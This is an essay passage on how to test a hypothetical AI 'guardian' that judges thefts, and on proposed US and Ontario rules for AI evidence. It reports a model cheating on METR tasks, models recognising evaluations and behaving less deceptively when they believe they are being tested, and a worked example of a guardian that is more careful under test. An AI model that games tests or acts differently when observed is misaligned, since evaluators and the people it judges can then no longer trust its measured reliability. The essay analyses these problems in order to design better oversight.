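Scores are also hard to interpret when a system passes a test without doing the task. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how favourably it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

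A test of the guardian could have the same problem. Suppose the guardian clears all 149 innocent people, but in 30 of those cases it finds a file naming the real thief. If the testers count the 30 cases as successes, they can say that its false conviction rate is below 2 percent. If they leave them out, they have 119 clean results and can only rule out rates of about 2.5 percent or more. If they count them as failures, the rate is 20 percent. Leaving them out seems right for estimating how often the guardian convicts innocent people, since those cases don't show how it weighs evidence, but Rosa might reasonably worry about a judge that searches for a file with the answer.

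Systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported on models whose written reasoning they could read. Over part of one model's training, the share of cases in which it wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. They also showed that believing they were in a test made models less likely to act deceptively.

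These tests concerned deception, not judging thefts. The figures also count only awareness that a model wrote down, so the true rate could be higher. Still, a guardian that can recognize tests could appear more reliable than it is. Suppose it convicts 0.5 percent of innocent people when it thinks it is being tested and 6 percent otherwise. If it recognizes nine test cases in ten, its measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.05 percent. In real cases it convicts 6 percent, which makes it worse than A and B.

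A guardian AI could take extra care in cases that look like tests without planning to deceive anyone, if its training rewarded that care. Testers could respond by mixing staged cases in with real ones. They could also have the guardian give verdicts on real accusations while human courts continue to decide them, then check which verdicts later evidence supports. The guardian would have little chance of telling these cases from ordinary work, but the testers would have to wait a long time, and many cases would never be settled.

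### What a court would ask for

American courts have begun to consider what a party must show before it can use a machine's conclusions as evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including when they rely on AI. But in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a witness who isn't an expert, such as a victim or a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Rosa could do the same with Sam.

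Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to AI evidence offered without an expert. The May 2026 redraft by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which recommends changes to the federal rules, would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to notify the other side in advance.

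According to the committee's draft note, a judge would usually consider whether the training data represented the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps, and whether somebody could reproduce its output. The judge should also ask whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, whether they and the opposing party have access to it, and whether the opposing party has learned enough about how it works.

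This is close to the divided burden of proof that suited Nozick's right to information. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the committee thinks a judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown it to be reliable, although an expert could change that by describing the training and showing a low error rate. The draft gives no threshold for a low error rate. It also requires only that the system be more likely than not to be reliable, a lower standard than the 95 percent confidence in the table.

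A guardian would need to pass a stricter test than Rule 707's, which governs what a jury may hear. The jury can still disbelieve the machine, and the committee suggests warning jurors not to assume its output is reliable just because a machine produced it. If the guardian gives the verdict itself, nobody can discount its mistakes afterwards.

The rule has not taken effect and may never. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a first draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took comments until February 2026. Trial lawyers objected that the term "machine-generated" might cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Other critics said the cost of experts would favour rich litigants. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union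 and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem was already arising, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed with its redraft, which would need a new round of comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Experts discussed the proposed rule with the committee in Boston on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

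Ontario may move faster. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal for civil cases there that was awaiting the attorney general's approval in November. Parties would have to disclose which AI system they used, how its makers trained it and what instructions they gave it, and judges would decide whether the result was reliable. These disclosures could be hard to get. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the best forensic tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to reveal how they work, although a hearing on reliability would need their error rates and validation studies. A judge can respond by refusing to admit the evidence, but Rosa has no such power over a guardian that already decides every case.

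### Who may choose the tests

If the agency chooses the tests, it can make the guardian look good without falsifying anything. Suppose it picks 149 innocent clients with contracts, receipts and neighbours who can say where they were, and the guardian clears them all. Independents keep fewer records, and the agency has never tested the guardian on them. Rosa would learn very little from the results about what to expect if a client accused her of theft.

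It would be better to let anyone add test cases and no one remove them than to give everyone a veto, because Joe Bock would veto any test whose answers disagreed with his tea leaves. Rosa could add cases of innocent people who keep no receipts, and Joe could add cases if he could show who was guilty without using tea leaves. Someone would have to check those answers, but that is a narrower job than judging the guardian, and people who disagree about procedures can often agree about a theft that several of them saw.

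Cases that opponents choose are good for finding faults but bad for estimating an overall error rate, since Rosa will look for the hardest ones. Testers should estimate that rate from accusations picked at random. They also need to set the pass mark and decide how to treat cheating before they see any results. Otherwise they could report only the figure they liked, which METR carefully avoided doing.

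Whether the guardian needs 51 clean cases or 209 to pass depends on how bad it is to punish an innocent person, which the testers' expertise alone can't settle. The people the guardian will judge have the best claim to decide that. They could vote on it, with independents voting on the same terms as clients, although the result would still depend on how they counted the votes.

A failed test must also have consequences. While human courts still decide cases, they can refuse to use a guardian that fails. Once the guardian has a monopoly on force, Rosa might prove that it convicts 6 percent of innocent people and find nobody who can act on the proof. Testing therefore has to happen before anyone gives the guardian that monopoly, and again after every update. Someone other than the guardian must also keep enough investigators and guards to take over if it fails.
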